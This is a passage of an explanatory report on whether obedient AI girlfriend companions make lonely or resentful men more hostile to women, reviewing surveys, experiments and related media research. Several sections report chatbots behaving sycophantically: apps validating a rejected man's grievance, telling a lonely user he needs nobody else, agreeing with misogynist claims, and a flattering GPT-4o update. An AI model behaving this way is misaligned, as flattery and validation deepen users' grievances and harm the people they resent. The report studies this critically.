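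People who have worked on the same complaints will use many of the same words, so the researchers compared each participant's speech with the words their own chatbot had used and with the words the chatbot had used with someone in the other group. Each utterance shared an average of 3.00 words with the participant's own chatbot and 2.79 with the other one, so the chatbot's style accounted for about one extra shared word in every five utterances. The difference was statistically significant, and it remained when the researchers removed remarks about the AI.

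In a second experiment, 20 teams solved a puzzle over video while an AI voice gave occasional hints. After the voice used a particular name for an object, the teams' use of that name rose by about 6 percentage points, or about 15 points when the voice sounded human and its hints were useful. Riedl and colleagues describe AI as a "social forcefield" that affects how people think and relate to each other. The evidence is much stronger for borrowed words than for these broader effects, since a person can pick up "sorry" from a chatbot without becoming more apologetic.

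Words that a user borrows from an AI companion could still matter. If Hannah calls his ex-girlfriend "high-maintenance", he may repeat the word to his friends. The experiment with Jennifer and John suggests that using a word can also affect his opinion of her. No study has tested the whole sequence, from the companion's words to the user's words to how he treats women. The interviews were also about the task and took place minutes after it, conditions that make borrowing most likely.

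Hannah's warmth might cause a different form of carry-over. *Assimilation-induced dehumanization* (Dolan, 2025) describes five experiments by the psychologists Hye-young Kim and Ann McGill on AI that seems to understand emotions. They reasoned that such an AI seems more human, so people begin to judge humans and machines by the same standard, which lowers their view of humans. In one experiment with 651 people, reading about an empathetic therapy program led participants to see people as more like machines or animals, but reading about a clever medical program did not.

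In another study, 280 people read that AI had either remarkable or very limited emotional abilities. Those who read the first version rated a typical person as less human. They also more often chose a gift card for Amazon over one for Costco, even after reading about Amazon's alleged mistreatment of its workers. But when a robot had plainly superhuman powers, such as X-ray vision, an emotionally expressive version made people seem more human instead.

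Participants in these experiments watched or read about an AI for a few minutes and did not get to know one. But if companions do have this effect, the cause would be their emotional skill rather than femininity or obedience, and the effect would not be limited to attitudes to women. Any study of Hannah should therefore ask about attitudes to men too. If users come to think less of everybody, the problem isn't sexism, and making Hannah more assertive might not help.

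### The missing trial

No published trial appears to have assigned people to an obedient or romantically available persona and then measured their sexism. Grogan and colleagues looked for submissiveness in romantic personas, but they tested models, not users. The voice experiments varied gender but not obedience. The closest test of obedience may be one that Hitron and colleagues mention, in which children watched a video of a man abusing a robot with long hair and a feminine voice. Boys showed less gender bias if the robot answered the man with a reasoned argument. That experiment varied how a female character responds to abuse, which is the relevant feature, but the children only watched the conversation and didn't take part in it.

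The existing experiments can't fill the gap because they test only a single session, while most fears about companions concern repeated use. Suppose each evening with an AI companion raises a man's hostility by 0.01 standard deviations and the effect never fades. After a month the total would be 0.3, which is large enough to worry about, but a one-session experiment would need around 157,000 people per group to detect the initial 0.01. If the effect instead wore off before the next evening, he would be no more hostile after a year than after a day. Measuring hostility after a single session can't show whether the effect would accumulate or fade.

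Short experiments can also exaggerate effects. Researchers usually test people immediately afterwards, when what they have just seen is still fresh, and reaction-time tests are especially sensitive to that. If a score returns to normal within hours, it is weak evidence of a change in beliefs. People who briefly use an unfamiliar chatbot in a laboratory also have no chance to form a habit, become attached or start comparing a girlfriend with it, so the idea that companions change expectations has hardly been tested.

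A better trial would be difficult but not impossibly large. Researchers could measure each person's hostility at the start and adjust for existing differences. If scores at the start and end correlate at 0.7, this roughly halves the number of people needed, to about 200 per group for an effect of 0.2 and 800 for an effect of 0.1. The researchers would also have to track who drops out. If users abandon a Hannah who argues with them, those who remain will be unusually tolerant of disagreement, and comparing them with the obedient Hannah's users would make the obedient version's effect look worse than it is.

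It would also be ethically difficult to give resentful men a product to find out whether it makes them worse. Researchers could avoid this by recruiting men who already use an obedient companion and randomly giving half of them a version that sometimes disagrees or refuses. If obedience had been making the men more hostile, and the effect is reversible, those with the new version should become less hostile. A companion company could run this trial through an ordinary software update if the users agreed to take part.

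## What happens when lonely or resentful men use AI girlfriends?

The evidence about lonely and resentful men is indirect because no one has run a trial of obedient companions. Surveys record who uses romantic companions, and a few studies include questions about sexism. Other trials have measured loneliness and dependence. Researchers and campaigners have looked at how incels discuss AI girlfriends and how companion apps reply to a man with a grievance.

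### Who uses romantic companions

Estimates of how many people use romantic companions vary widely. Brian Willoughby and Jason Carroll surveyed nearly 3,000 American adults for the Institute for Family Studies' *Counterfeit Connections* (2025), and 19 per cent said they had chatted with an AI system meant to simulate a romantic partner. That included 31 per cent of men and 23 per cent of women aged 30 or under, and 15 per cent of older men and 10 per cent of older women. The survey deliberately included extra young adults, which probably raised the overall figure.

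A survey that Elon University ran in May 2026 found a much smaller group of people using chatbots for romance. *The Rise of AI Companions* (Imagining the Digital Future Center, 2026) reports that 27 per cent of American adults online had used a chatbot for social, emotional or personal purposes in the previous six months. Only 9 per cent of those people had used one for romantic chat, or about 2.4 per cent of adults online. Some of the gap arises because Willoughby and Carroll asked whether people had ever tried a romantic chatbot. The Elon survey also first selected users of general models such as ChatGPT, so it may have missed some people who used only a romance app.

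Women and people in relationships also report using romantic AI companions. *Secret Soulmates* (Willoughby, Carroll and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,431 Americans aged 18 to 30 who were dating, engaged or married. Fifteen per cent said they often chatted with a romantic AI companion. The figure was 17.7 per cent for men and over 10 per cent for women, and it was higher for married people (17.3 per cent) than for people who were dating (13.3 per cent). The researchers used trick questions to catch inattentive people, but these figures may still be too high, because participants came from commercial survey panels, where careless answers can noticeably inflate the figure for an uncommon behaviour. The researchers also cite a Gallup survey in which 10 per cent of people aged 18 to 28 used an AI girlfriend or boyfriend at least monthly.

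Most people who use AI for company don't have an AI girlfriend. In the Elon survey, 16 per cent of those who used a chatbot for social or personal purposes had given it a gender, and 55 per cent of those had made it female. A survey of "AI companion users" may therefore include few men with an AI girlfriend, and readers may learn little about these men from its averages.

### Hostile sexism and the wish for an artificial partner

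Connor Leshner and Jessica Johnson asked 223 undergraduates at a university in western Canada to imagine friendships and sexual relationships with robots. Men with higher hostile sexism scores were more interested in sex with robots, according to *Sexist men show a greater interest in “robosexuality,” study finds* (Dolan, 2024). Men were also more interested than women on average, and hostile sexism partly explained that difference, according to *Technically in love* (Leshner, 2021), the thesis behind the study.

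This seems to be only limited evidence of selection, meaning that men who are already hostile choose the product, because the students had no robot to choose and most people found the idea of a sex robot unappealing. Leshner told Dolan that the sample was too small for any major conclusions. The friendship result also makes it harder to apply the study to AI girlfriends. According to Leshner and Johnson's journal article (2024), people with higher hostile sexism were less interested in being friends with a robot. An AI girlfriend mostly offers conversation, which is closer to friendship than to sex.

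For *Digital companions*, a student project at Durham University, Arvidsson (2026) surveyed 401 men in the United Kingdom aged 18 to 25 about sexism and the AI they used. They answered 12 questions about "relational" use, such as whether they thought of their AI as something like a companion or friend, and five about using it as a tool. They also completed the full Ambivalent Sexism Inventory, except for those who identified as gay, because Arvidsson judged that its statements assume heterosexual relationships.

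Men who related to AI as a companion scored higher on hostile sexism. The correlation was 0.44, about twice what Sim and colleagues found between hostile sexism and the use of image generators. Relating to AI this way also correlated with psychological entitlement, a general belief that one deserves more than others (0.35), and with benevolent sexism (0.27). When Arvidsson included all three traits in one statistical model, each was still linked to companion-like use independently of the other two. Together they accounted for 25 per cent of the variation in how much men related to AI as a companion.

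This is the strongest sign so far that men who form bonds with AI are more hostile to women than other men. It has three weaknesses as evidence about AI girlfriends. The questions covered any AI, including ChatGPT, and did not establish whether the men thought of it as a woman, so a man could get a high relational score by calling a genderless chatbot his friend. Some people also tend to agree with any survey statement, which would raise their scores for relational use, sexism and entitlement together. This can't fully explain the result, because men who agreed with the relational statements tended to disagree with the ones about AI as a tool. Finally, Arvidsson surveyed each man once, so the data can't show whether his hostility came before his attachment to AI.

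The two studies' findings on friendship also conflict. Hostile sexism was associated with less interest in a robot friend among the Canadian students, but with more friend-like use of AI among the British men. Imagining a robot in the house is different from using a chatbot on one's phone, and the Canadian result on friendship covered women as well as men. It will be hard to say which result applies to men who have an AI girlfriend until a survey compares them with similar men who don't.

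### Why a link does not prove influence

Even if that survey existed and found that men with AI girlfriends were twice as likely as other men to be very hostile to women, it would not show that the product had made them more hostile, as a simple example illustrates.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 men, 200 are high in hostile sexism. Ten per cent of these 200 men use an AI girlfriend, as do 4 per cent of the other 800, which gives 20 hostile users and 32 others. A survey would find that 38 per cent of users (20 of 52) are high in hostile sexism, compared with 19 per cent of non-users (180 of 948). Using the product has changed no one's attitude in this example, so the whole difference comes from who chose it.

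Now suppose that hostile men are no more likely than others to choose an AI girlfriend. Of the 52 users, about 10 are hostile at the start, and using the product makes another 10 hostile. A survey taken afterwards would give almost the same results.

| | Hostile men choose the product | The product makes men hostile |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile users before they start | 20 of 52 | 10 of 52 |
| Hostile users when surveyed | 20 of 52 (38%) | 20 of 52 (38%) |
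| Hostile non-users when surveyed | 180 of 948 (19%) | 190 of 948 (20%) |

A single survey can't separate selection from influence, because that requires measuring men's attitudes before they start using a companion. Arvidsson's correlation has the same problem. It fits Arvidsson's suggestion that hostile men may like AI because it is predictable and easy to control, which would be selection. It also fits theories Arvidsson mentions in which giving orders to machines increases entitlement, which would be influence.

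Even if hostile men were much more likely than other men to use AI girlfriends, most hostile men would not use one, and most users would not be especially hostile. In the example, 180 of the 200 hostile men have no AI girlfriend, and 32 of the 52 users are not especially hostile, so a company that treated every customer as a misogynist would be wrong about most of them.

Even if hostile men are more likely to choose AI girlfriends, the product could still harm them. A hostile man of 20 might normally become less hostile as he gets to know more women. If he spends those years with Hannah instead, his hostility score may stay the same. Researchers who measured him before and after would see no change, and could detect the missed improvement only by comparing him with similar men who had no companion. The table leaves out this possibility because it assumes that attitudes stay the same unless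 the product changes them.

### Loneliness and grievance

A man can be lonely without blaming women for it, though public discussion often treats lonely men and resentful men as one group. The difference seems to matter in Arvidsson's data, where relational use of AI correlated much more weakly with loneliness (0.18) than with hostile sexism (0.44), and not at all with general wellbeing.

Other surveys find a clearer link with loneliness, in women as well as men. In the survey by the Institute for Family Studies, more than half of the men who used AI for sexual or romantic purposes reported high levels of loneliness, almost double the rate among other men. Of the women who used AI this way, 52 per cent also reported high levels of loneliness. PsyPost's *Romantic AI use is surprisingly common and linked to poorer mental health* reports Willoughby's caution that it is unclear whether lonely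 people turn to AI or time with AI makes people lonelier.

Some people say they started using AI companions because they were lonely. In *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026), an interview study of young adults, one participant turned to an AI companion because of loneliness and an emotionally abusive mother. Another began when her boyfriend wanted to break up with her and she was "not feeling great" about herself. In *Youth and emotional vulnerability predict chatbot appeal*, Greenwood and Shang (2026) surveyed 361 people from an online panel, aged 18 to 24 or 48 to 54. Lonelier people, and those more anxious about being abandoned, were more likely to find chatbots easier to deal with than humans. The link with loneliness appeared only in the younger group, though the difference between the groups was not quite statistically significant.

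Fear of rejection is another plausible motive. *Study explores how virtual “girlfriend experiences” tap evolved relationship motivations* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2026) describes a theoretical review by Désirée Popelka and colleagues, who argue that AI companions appeal to people partly because users control the conversation and cannot be rejected. They also suggest that getting used to this could make the demands of real relationships harder to tolerate, but acknowledge that direct evidence is limited.

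A man who dreads rejection may choose Hannah because she can't reject him, even if he doesn't resent women. Resentment requires a further belief, for example that women owed him a chance and unfairly refused it. Arvidsson's finding on entitlement is therefore interesting, although the questions were about deserving good things in general, not about women. Arvidsson also found that insecure attachment did not strengthen the link between relational use and loneliness. The model of sexism and entitlement didn't include loneliness, so it can't show whether men who are both lonely and resentful are especially drawn to AI, or whether AI affects them more.

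The best survey evidence on expectations comes from people who already have a partner. *Secret Soulmates* reports that 50 per cent (in its summary) or 60 per cent (in its main text) of frequent users wished their partner behaved more like their AI companion. More than 60 per cent of the men who regularly used a companion wished their partner looked more like it, compared with 40 per cent of the women.

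These answers could mean that companions change what people expect of a partner, or that people in unhappy relationships go looking for a companion. The survey gives no figure for how many non-users wish their partner behaved differently, which would be a useful comparison. Willoughby and colleagues state in a summary heading that "secret soulmates" make real relationships less stable, but concede in the text below it that their data can't show which came first.

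### How incels discuss AI girlfriends

The manosphere is a loose group of online communities that blame women or feminism for men's troubles. It includes incels, who call themselves involuntarily celibate. Some incels discuss AI girlfriends as a substitute for women, according to *The Partner Who Cannot Refuse* (2026) by Diverting Hate, a non-profit that works against online radicalisation. Diverting Hate cites a 2024 analysis in which incels described AI girlfriends as a remedy for women's supposed failings and as a reward that real women had refused them. It also quotes a forum user who was delighted that he could do anything he wanted with his companion. Myron Gaines, a podcaster popular in the manosphere, has presented AI sex robots as a replacement for women.

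These posts show that obedience attracts at least some hostile men, who explicitly connect it with their complaints about women. The posts are better evidence of selection than the Canadian students' answers about imaginary robots, but they don't show how many incels use a companion. People also post to impress or provoke other members, and a man content with his AI girlfriend may have stopped visiting the forum.

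The posts are weak evidence that AI girlfriends make men more hostile to women, because the men who wrote them already belonged to a hostile community. A man who spends his evenings with an AI girlfriend instead of on an incel forum may even become less angry, because he reads fewer attacks on women. Or he may use both, and treat Hannah's obedience as proof that the forum was right about what women should be like. Researchers could test these predictions by following forum members over time and recording when they start to use a companion.

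### What companion use does to loneliness

Research on the effects of AI companions has concentrated on loneliness. Grohol (2026), in *AI as a Therapist, Companion, and Romantic Partner*, reports that De Freitas and colleagues found significant reductions in loneliness across several studies. But he warns that lonely people are more likely to start using companions, and that the long-term effects are poorly understood. Research on romantic use is even less developed and relies on observational studies rather than randomised trials.

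Reviewers differ mainly in how much weight they give the early results. Vannoy, Cadieux and Lyubomirsky (2026), in *Human 2.0?*, conclude that companions may provide temporary support and a sense of connection, but that findings are inconsistent and depend on how people use the companions. The review *Human-like conversational agents as social partners* classes benefits for loneliness as "emerging" where experiments or long-term data support them, and as "preliminary" where they rest on interviews or single surveys. It describes dependence as a documented problem for some groups of users, but says nobody has established how large the problem is in the general population.

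*My Boyfriend is AI* (2025) analysed 1,506 posts from a Reddit community for people with AI partners. In 9.5 per cent of them, users described emotional dependence or addiction, and one user compared losing a companion to the death of a good friend. Seventy-one per cent of posts mentioned no harm, but harm may be more common among users than this suggests, because people who join such a community are likely to be fond of their companions and may not mention a problem when posting about something else.

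The best-known trial used ChatGPT instead of a companion app. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), researchers from OpenAI and MIT assigned 981 people to use it by text or voice for four weeks. Participants who chose to use it more each day ended up lonelier and more dependent on it. Participants who heard a voice of the opposite gender also reported more loneliness and emotional dependence at the end than those who heard a voice of their own gender.

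The result on voices is relevant to Hannah because it suggests that a woman's voice may affect how attached a man becomes. But it also applied to women who heard a male voice, so it isn't evidence that female personas are especially dangerous. The link with time spent may not be causal, because participants who were becoming lonelier may have used the chatbot more. The researchers also measured loneliness, contact with other people, dependence and problematic use, but not attitudes to women. If a man became less lonely with Hannah but more hostile to women, a trial like this would record only the drop in loneliness.

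Conversations with AI can change how people behave towards others, at least briefly. Vannoy and colleagues describe an experiment in which students talked to an AI about either good social interactions or breathing exercises. Those who discussed social interactions reported more contact with people the next day, and two days later they responded more quickly in conversation with a stranger. That AI directed the students' attention to other people, so a companion that tells a lonely man he needs nobody else might have the opposite effect.

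### How companions answer a man with a grievance

Researchers know little about what chatbots tell users about women. For *Invisible No More*, McGlynn, McDermott and colleagues (2026) searched for research on chatbots and violence against women and girls, and found 2,345 records. Only 16 were relevant, including 12 academic studies and four reports by organisations such as UNESCO. Five of the academic studies were peer-reviewed. Six concerned Replika, and nine relied on data from 2023 or earlier.

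McGlynn and colleagues were looking for studies of chatbots that commit, assist, act out or excuse violence against women, so they left out studies of men abusing chatbots and studies of general gender bias in AI. Their count therefore can't show how much research exists on whether companions change men's attitudes.

One chapter of the report covers chatbots that make abuse seem normal, either by agreeing with misogynistic statements or by letting them pass. In its examples, Replika agreed with a user's insult about women in general and responded enthusiastically to statements in favour of sexual violence, and an early version of ChatGPT produced text that played down how common and harmful rape is. McGlynn and colleagues argue that people who often see such replies stop reacting to abuse with alarm, and that a caring, humanlike manner makes the replies more believable. The experiments on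 lifelike chatbots in the previous section give some support to the claim about manner. The examples show only what older chatbots wrote, and the report did not test whether users changed their minds.

In 2026, Diverting Hate tested three newer apps: Character.AI, Kindroid and CrushOn.AI. Its staff posed as four kinds of men that the manosphere tries to recruit, and sent 102 scripted prompts in total.

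| Scripted user | Character.AI | Kindroid | CrushOn.AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lonely man who is withdrawing from other people | Urged him to find people to lean on, then promised to stay forever | Approved of his withdrawal | Told him he needed nobody else, and made sexual advances |
| A man whom a woman called Jess has rejected | Played Jess, and said that "maybe" she had been wrong | At first said it was not Jess, later called her decision a mistake | Played Jess, and said she had secretly wanted him |
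| A man who orders the character to have no opinions or limits | Agreed | Resisted, saying "I'm not yours to own" | Agreed |
| A man who claims that women are incapable of loyalty | Disagreed, then comforted him | Disagreed, then comforted him | Partly agreed, then took his side against critics |

The last script comes closest to the worry about resentful men. The Character.AI and Kindroid characters both challenged the man when he stated his view of women openly. He then said that this was the only place where nobody would call him a misogynist for how he felt. Both characters became gentler and told him that feeling hurt or frustrated did not make him a misogynist. Diverting Hate concludes that they stopped resisting as soon as he presented his belief as a feeling.

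That reading is too harsh on two of the apps. A good counsellor might also tell a man that being hurt doesn't make him a misogynist, and then return to what he had said about women. The published replies don't show whether the character keeps disagreeing with the belief while comforting him, which is the important question. CrushOn.AI failed much more clearly, because its character told him that his critics were afraid to face the facts.

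The script about Jess is stronger evidence of a problem. On all three apps, the character eventually pleased the man by giving him some reason to think that a real woman's refusal had been a mistake. Someone who already believes that women don't know what they want could take this as confirmation.

The test was small, with only 12 conversations of eight or nine prompts each if each scripted man was tried once on each app. Chatbots can give different replies to the same prompt, so repeating the test might have produced different results. Diverting Hate also campaigns against the manosphere and chose which replies to publish, although it included some that contradict its report's title, such as Kindroid's refusal to let the user own it. It didn't test male characters or female users. If a male companion would just as readily tell a rejected woman that her ex was wrong, the apps are sycophantic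 towards everybody, and the remedy has little to do with gender.

### What agreement does to the user

The change from argument to comfort fits what researchers know about sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to agree with and flatter their users. Diverting Hate cites a 2026 study in which leading models endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. Grohol writes that models are most likely to validate a view when the user seems confident of it or emotionally invested in it. A man who has just described being rejected is likely to be both confident of his view and emotionally invested in it.

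A company can make this worse by accident. McGlynn and colleagues describe an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users, encourage their anger and urge them to act on impulse. OpenAI had relied too heavily on short-term signals such as users' thumbs-up ratings. Before release, some expert testers thought the model seemed slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, and people who tried the update liked it. The company began to withdraw it three days after launch. Replika also lets users vote on replies, so a companion company could make the same mistake with a character whose users want her to take their side.

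Sycophancy does not explain all of companions' faults. In a study that McGlynn and colleagues cite, a woman's male Replika companion "confessed" to getting drunk and cheating on her. Presumably she had not asked for that, and it is hard to see it as flattery. McGlynn and colleagues take it as a sign that stereotypes in the training data can override the commercial incentive to please users. Making a companion less agreeable therefore might not stop it from repeating clichés about men and women.

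In the Elon survey, 35 per cent of people who used chatbots for social or personal purposes said that their chatbot sometimes agreed with them too much. But noticing this in general may not help them much when the chatbot takes their side in a quarrel.

Myra Cheng and colleagues tested the effect of such agreement in two experiments with 1,604 people, reported in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025). In one experiment, participants discussed a real conflict from their lives with an AI model. Those who talked to a sycophantic version became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship.

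This is the best available evidence that an agreeable chatbot could make a resentful man worse, because it shows that a chatbot's agreement can change what people think about a dispute with a real person. It does not show that agreement makes them think worse of a whole group. A man could leave the conversation certain that his ex-girlfriend had treated him unfairly, without changing his opinion of women. His opinion of women is more likely to worsen if he already explains her behaviour by her sex, as the man in Diverting Hate's last script does, and the chatbot agrees.

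The participants also rated the sycophantic replies as better, trusted that version more and were more willing to use it again. A man may therefore rate a conversation highly even though it strengthened his grievance, and a company that judges its companion by customer satisfaction would count that conversation as a success.

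## What do studies of games, pornography and sex dolls add?

No trial has tested obedient AI companions, so people on both sides of the argument rely on evidence about older products. Like these companions, sexualised video games, pornography and sex dolls present women who can't refuse the men using them. Researchers have studied games and pornography for decades.

### Rehearsal or outlet

Some Replika users insult their companions or act out violence against them. Fortune (2022) describes a man who pretended to hit his AI girlfriend and pull her hair, then came back to beg for forgiveness.

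Critics think a man who abuses an AI girlfriend is practising abuse. Olivia Gambelin, who runs a network of AI ethics specialists, argues in Jezebel's *People Are Creating Sexbot Girlfriends and Treating Them as Punching Bags* (2022) that acting out abuse makes it seem normal, whether the target is a bot or a person, and that the user is "creating a habit". Maria Kuznetsova, a fellow at Harvard's Carr Center for Human Rights Policy, argues that because an AI girlfriend can never say no, users may practise crossing boundaries that real women would defend.

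One psychological theory of how this could happen is that people store scripts in memory for how situations usually go, and follow them when a similar situation arises. *Effects of violent and nonviolent sexualized media* (Burnay, Kepes and Bushman, 2021) applies the theory to media that show women as sex objects. A man who uses such media can learn a script for how to treat women, and each rehearsal makes the script harder to change.

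Eugenia Kuyda, Replika's founder, told Jezebel that a safe space for taking out anger or playing out dark fantasies may be beneficial, because users then won't behave that way in real life. She also said that Replika's characters object to abuse, which would make them less of an outlet for anger than her argument implies.

The two theories predict opposite changes, but both could be right. A man might feel calmer tonight after insulting Hannah and still be quicker to insult a woman next year. Or what he does with Hannah may have no effect on how he treats women.

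### Sexualised video games

A meta-analysis averages the results of many studies. The meta-analyses on sexualised media give their results as correlations. A correlation of 0.1 corresponds to a difference of about 0.2 standard deviations between two groups of equal size.

*Does sexualization in video games cause harm in players?* (Ferguson, Sauer and colleagues, 2022) pooled 15 studies of sexism or misogyny with 15,938 participants. The average correlation between sexualised games and these attitudes was 0.04 (p = 0.07), or about 0.08 standard deviations, and the paper concluded that the games were not related to sexism. Correlations tended to be weaker in better-designed studies and in studies with fewer signs that the researchers' expectations had influenced the results.

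Burnay and colleagues reached a more pessimistic conclusion about sexualised media in general. For games, they found an average correlation of 0.12 between sexualised content and a mix of outcomes, including sexism and aggression. This was based on 16 results from 1,192 people, with a margin of error from 0.00 to 0.24.

The two teams' results differ less than their conclusions suggest. The margin of error around Ferguson and colleagues' estimate runs from roughly zero to 0.08, which lies entirely within Burnay and colleagues' range. Both results are compatible with a small effect or almost none. The teams also used different rules for including studies. Burnay and colleagues left out studies that recorded only how much people played, because hours of play don't measure how much sexualised content someone saw.

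The dispute over quality partly continues an older one about violent games. Ferguson (2018) warned that research on sexist games risked repeating the mistakes of research on violent games, including unreliable designs, exaggerated accounts of mixed findings and a lack of interest in null results. He told PsyPost, in *Sexualized video games are not causing harm to male or female players* (2022), that society was probably scapegoating fiction, though he supports better female characters in games. On the other side, Bushman helped develop the theory of aggression that his team's review uses. When researchers on each side have a position to defend, large studies with measures chosen in advance are more useful than another review that averages the results of small ones.

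For *Sexist Games = Sexist Gamers?* (2015), Breuer, Kowert and colleagues surveyed German players aged 14 and over across three years. Among the 824 people they analysed, sexist attitudes were not related to daily playing time or preferred genres, in men or in women. A sample that size would probably be enough to detect a correlation of 0.1, but detecting one of 0.04 takes about 4,900 people. The panel had also shrunk from 4,500 people in the first wave to 2,199 in the second and 902 in the third, according to TechRaptor's *Study Finds No Link Between Sexism and Gaming* (2015), and those who remained may not have been typical. The attitude questions were about gender roles, so a player could have grown more resentful of women without changing his answers.

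A much larger survey, *Video Games Exposure and Sexism in a Representative Sample of Adolescents* (Bègue, Sarda and colleagues, 2017), did find a link between gaming and sexism. It covered 13,520 French pupils aged 11 to 19. Those who played more agreed slightly more that a woman is mainly made for having and raising children. After adjustment for sex, age, social background, religion and television, each additional standard deviation of play (about 2.6 hours a day) was associated with 0.07 standard deviations more agreement. The link with religiosity was almost three times as strong. The researchers measured sexism with a single question and did not ask which games the pupils played. They also surveyed each pupil only once, so, as they acknowledge, the link may arise because sexist pupils play more.

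*Gendered violence and sexualized representations in video games* (2024) reports the experiments most relevant to Hannah. In three experiments with a total of 200 people in the United Kingdom and Malaysia, researchers varied the gender of the player's enemies, how revealing the characters' clothes were, and how much agency the characters had. They found minimal evidence that these changes affected hostile sexism, benevolent sexism or implicit associations. This is mildly reassuring, because agency is the closest thing to obedience that game research has studied. But each experiment had only about 67 people, split between two versions of a game, so the researchers could reliably detect only effects of about 0.7 standard deviations or more, which is larger than most media effects.

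Even if some gaming communities are hostile to women, the games may not be the cause. *Contrary to stereotypes, gamers tend to be more inclusive* (Dolan, 2026) reports a survey analysis that found players held more inclusive values than the American public. The researchers suggest that online hostility comes from the dynamics of particular communities. The same could be true of AI companions, if a man learns his resentment on a forum and only repeats it to a companion.

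### Pornography

Burnay and colleagues combined 166 studies with 124,236 participants. The media studied ranged from adverts with scantily dressed women to hardcore pornography. The table shows the average correlations, with the number of results used for each in brackets. Both columns compare this material with neutral media.

| | Sexualised material | Sexualised and violent material |
|---|---|---|
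| **By outcome** | | |
| Aggressive behaviour | 0.19 (71) | 0.33 (18) |
| Objectifying women | 0.29 (22) | – |
| Accepting myths about rape | 0.09 (71) | 0.14 (12) |
| Sexism | 0.11 (50) | 0.02 (8) |
| **By type of study** | | |
| Single surveys | 0.17 (99) | 0.27 (19) |
| Experiments | 0.14 (106) | 0.28 (14) |
| Studies over time | 0.11 (34) | too few |

The experiments matter most because their results can't be explained by aggressive people choosing sexualised material. Their average effect is close to the surveys', which suggests that the material has some influence, at least immediately afterwards. But the experiments usually measured substitutes for aggression, such as giving a stranger unpleasant electric shocks. The surveys asked about real aggression but relied on people to report it honestly.

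Violence makes a clear difference to aggressive behaviour but not to attitudes. The violent material has a lower average for sexism, but this is probably due to chance, as there are only eight results. For Hannah's user, this suggests that acting out an assault may be riskier than acting out a consensual sexual scene, and that a sexism questionnaire might not detect the harm.

The figure for sexism is the most relevant here, but it is one of the less reliable. Most studies did not separate hostile from benevolent sexism, so Burnay and colleagues could not either. Their checks for outliers and unpublished results also suggested that the average was too high or too low. The larger figure for objectification comes partly from mild statements that a man can accept without resenting women, for example that it is fine for boys to care only about good-looking women.

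Results also varied widely. Across all outcomes the average correlation was 0.16, but a new study could plausibly find anything from −0.11 to 0.41. The review found similar effects in men and women, and no trend with age. A newer meta-analysis in *Psychological Bulletin*, which covers misogynistic content in media ranging from pornography to song lyrics, reached a different result. The University of Bern's *Consumption of misogynistic media content increases negative reactions towards women* (2026) reports particularly serious consequences for men and young people. Content that insults women may affect men more than content that only sexualises women. If so, what Hannah says about women could affect male users more than how she looks.

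Reviews limited to pornography have found links too. Burnay and colleagues list two meta-analyses. One from 2016 found a correlation of 0.28 between pornography use and acts of sexual aggression. The other, from 2010, left out experiments and found a correlation of 0.18 between pornography and attitudes that support violence against women.

Sceptics reply that sexual violence has not risen with the supply of pornography. *Exploring the psychological characteristics and risk-related cognitions of individuals who own sex dolls* (Harper, Lievesley and Wanless, 2022) cites reviews in which rates of sexual violence fell in many Western countries as people watched more pornography. This contradicts Kuznetsova, who writes that internet pornography has led to more sexual violence. However, national trends can't rule out a modest effect on some men, because policing, alcohol use and the age of the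 population also affect crime. *Development and validation of a measure of attitudes towards sex doll ownership* (Harper, Lievesley and colleagues, 2025) goes further, stating that meta-analyses do not support a link between pornography and sexual aggression. That overstates the case, since several do. The disagreement is about whether the studies included in those meta-analyses are sound.

The evidence linking pornography to hostile sexism is weaker. *Pornography, sexual orientation and ambivalent sexism in young adults in Spain* (2024) surveyed 2,346 people. Men who had watched pornography in the past year had a median hostile sexism score of 33, compared with 30 for men who hadn't, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.08). Among women the difference was smaller, 21 against 19, but significant. The men's result probably fell short of significance because 88 per cent of them had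 watched pornography, which left only 140 who hadn't for comparison. If most young men come to use AI companions, researchers could have the same difficulty finding enough non-users to compare them with.

### Sex dolls

A sex doll resembles an AI girlfriend more closely than a pornographic film does. The owner chooses its appearance, it is always available, and some owners regard it as a partner. However, there is less research on dolls than on games or pornography.

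Harper and colleagues compared 158 male doll owners with 135 other men. Owners were more inclined to see women as sex objects and to feel sexually entitled (both d = 0.33). They also agreed more with a set of statements that treat women as unknowable (d = 0.30), including one that most women cannot be trusted. The researchers interpret their results as signs of confusion or insecurity about women rather than hatred, but this is a generous reading because the scale includes distrust.

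The study can't settle the matter because its published results leave out the most relevant questionnaire, a standard scale of hostility towards women. Harper and colleagues gave it to participants but dropped it after peer reviewers objected to the number of measures. They say that removing it and several others made no substantive difference to their findings.

They also asked the men to read scenes of harassment, assault and rape, imagine themselves as the perpetrator, and rate how likely they would be to act the same way and how much they would enjoy it. Owners scored 1.74 out of 7 and non-owners 1.82, a difference of only 0.08 standard deviations. After the researchers adjusted for attitudes, personality and other traits, owning a doll was associated with lower scores. They suggest that dolls may be an outlet.

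That result only weakly supports the outlet theory. If dolls made men more aggressive by making them feel entitled, adjusting for entitlement would hide part of the harm. Owners were also recruited on doll forums, through an advertisement that presented the survey as a check on whether society's beliefs about them were accurate, so they had a reason to answer carefully. The other men came from a paid survey panel, and 39 per cent of them were interested in having a doll. Comparing owners with those men alone would help separate the effects of owning a doll from those of wanting one.

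Jeanne Desbuleux and Johannes Fuss asked sex doll users whether dolls had changed their view of women. Dolan (2022), in *Researchers “astonished” by the number of individuals who consider sex dolls*, reports that about 70 per cent of the 217 participants, nearly all of them men, said no. About 6 per cent described a positive change and 2.3 per cent a negative one, while nearly 10 per cent said they had become less interested in women. People are poor judges of gradual changes in themselves, and few would admit that a doll had made them despise women. The loss of interest still matters because AI companions might have the same effect.

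About half the doll owners studied considered their doll an ideal partner or a temporary substitute for one, and the rest used it as a sex toy. Those who saw their doll as more human were slightly more hostile to women, but only in the group that treated the doll as a partner. Desbuleux cautioned that the cause is unclear. A man who distrusts women may become more attached to a doll, or years with a doll may make women seem worse by comparison.

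### Does venting reduce anger?

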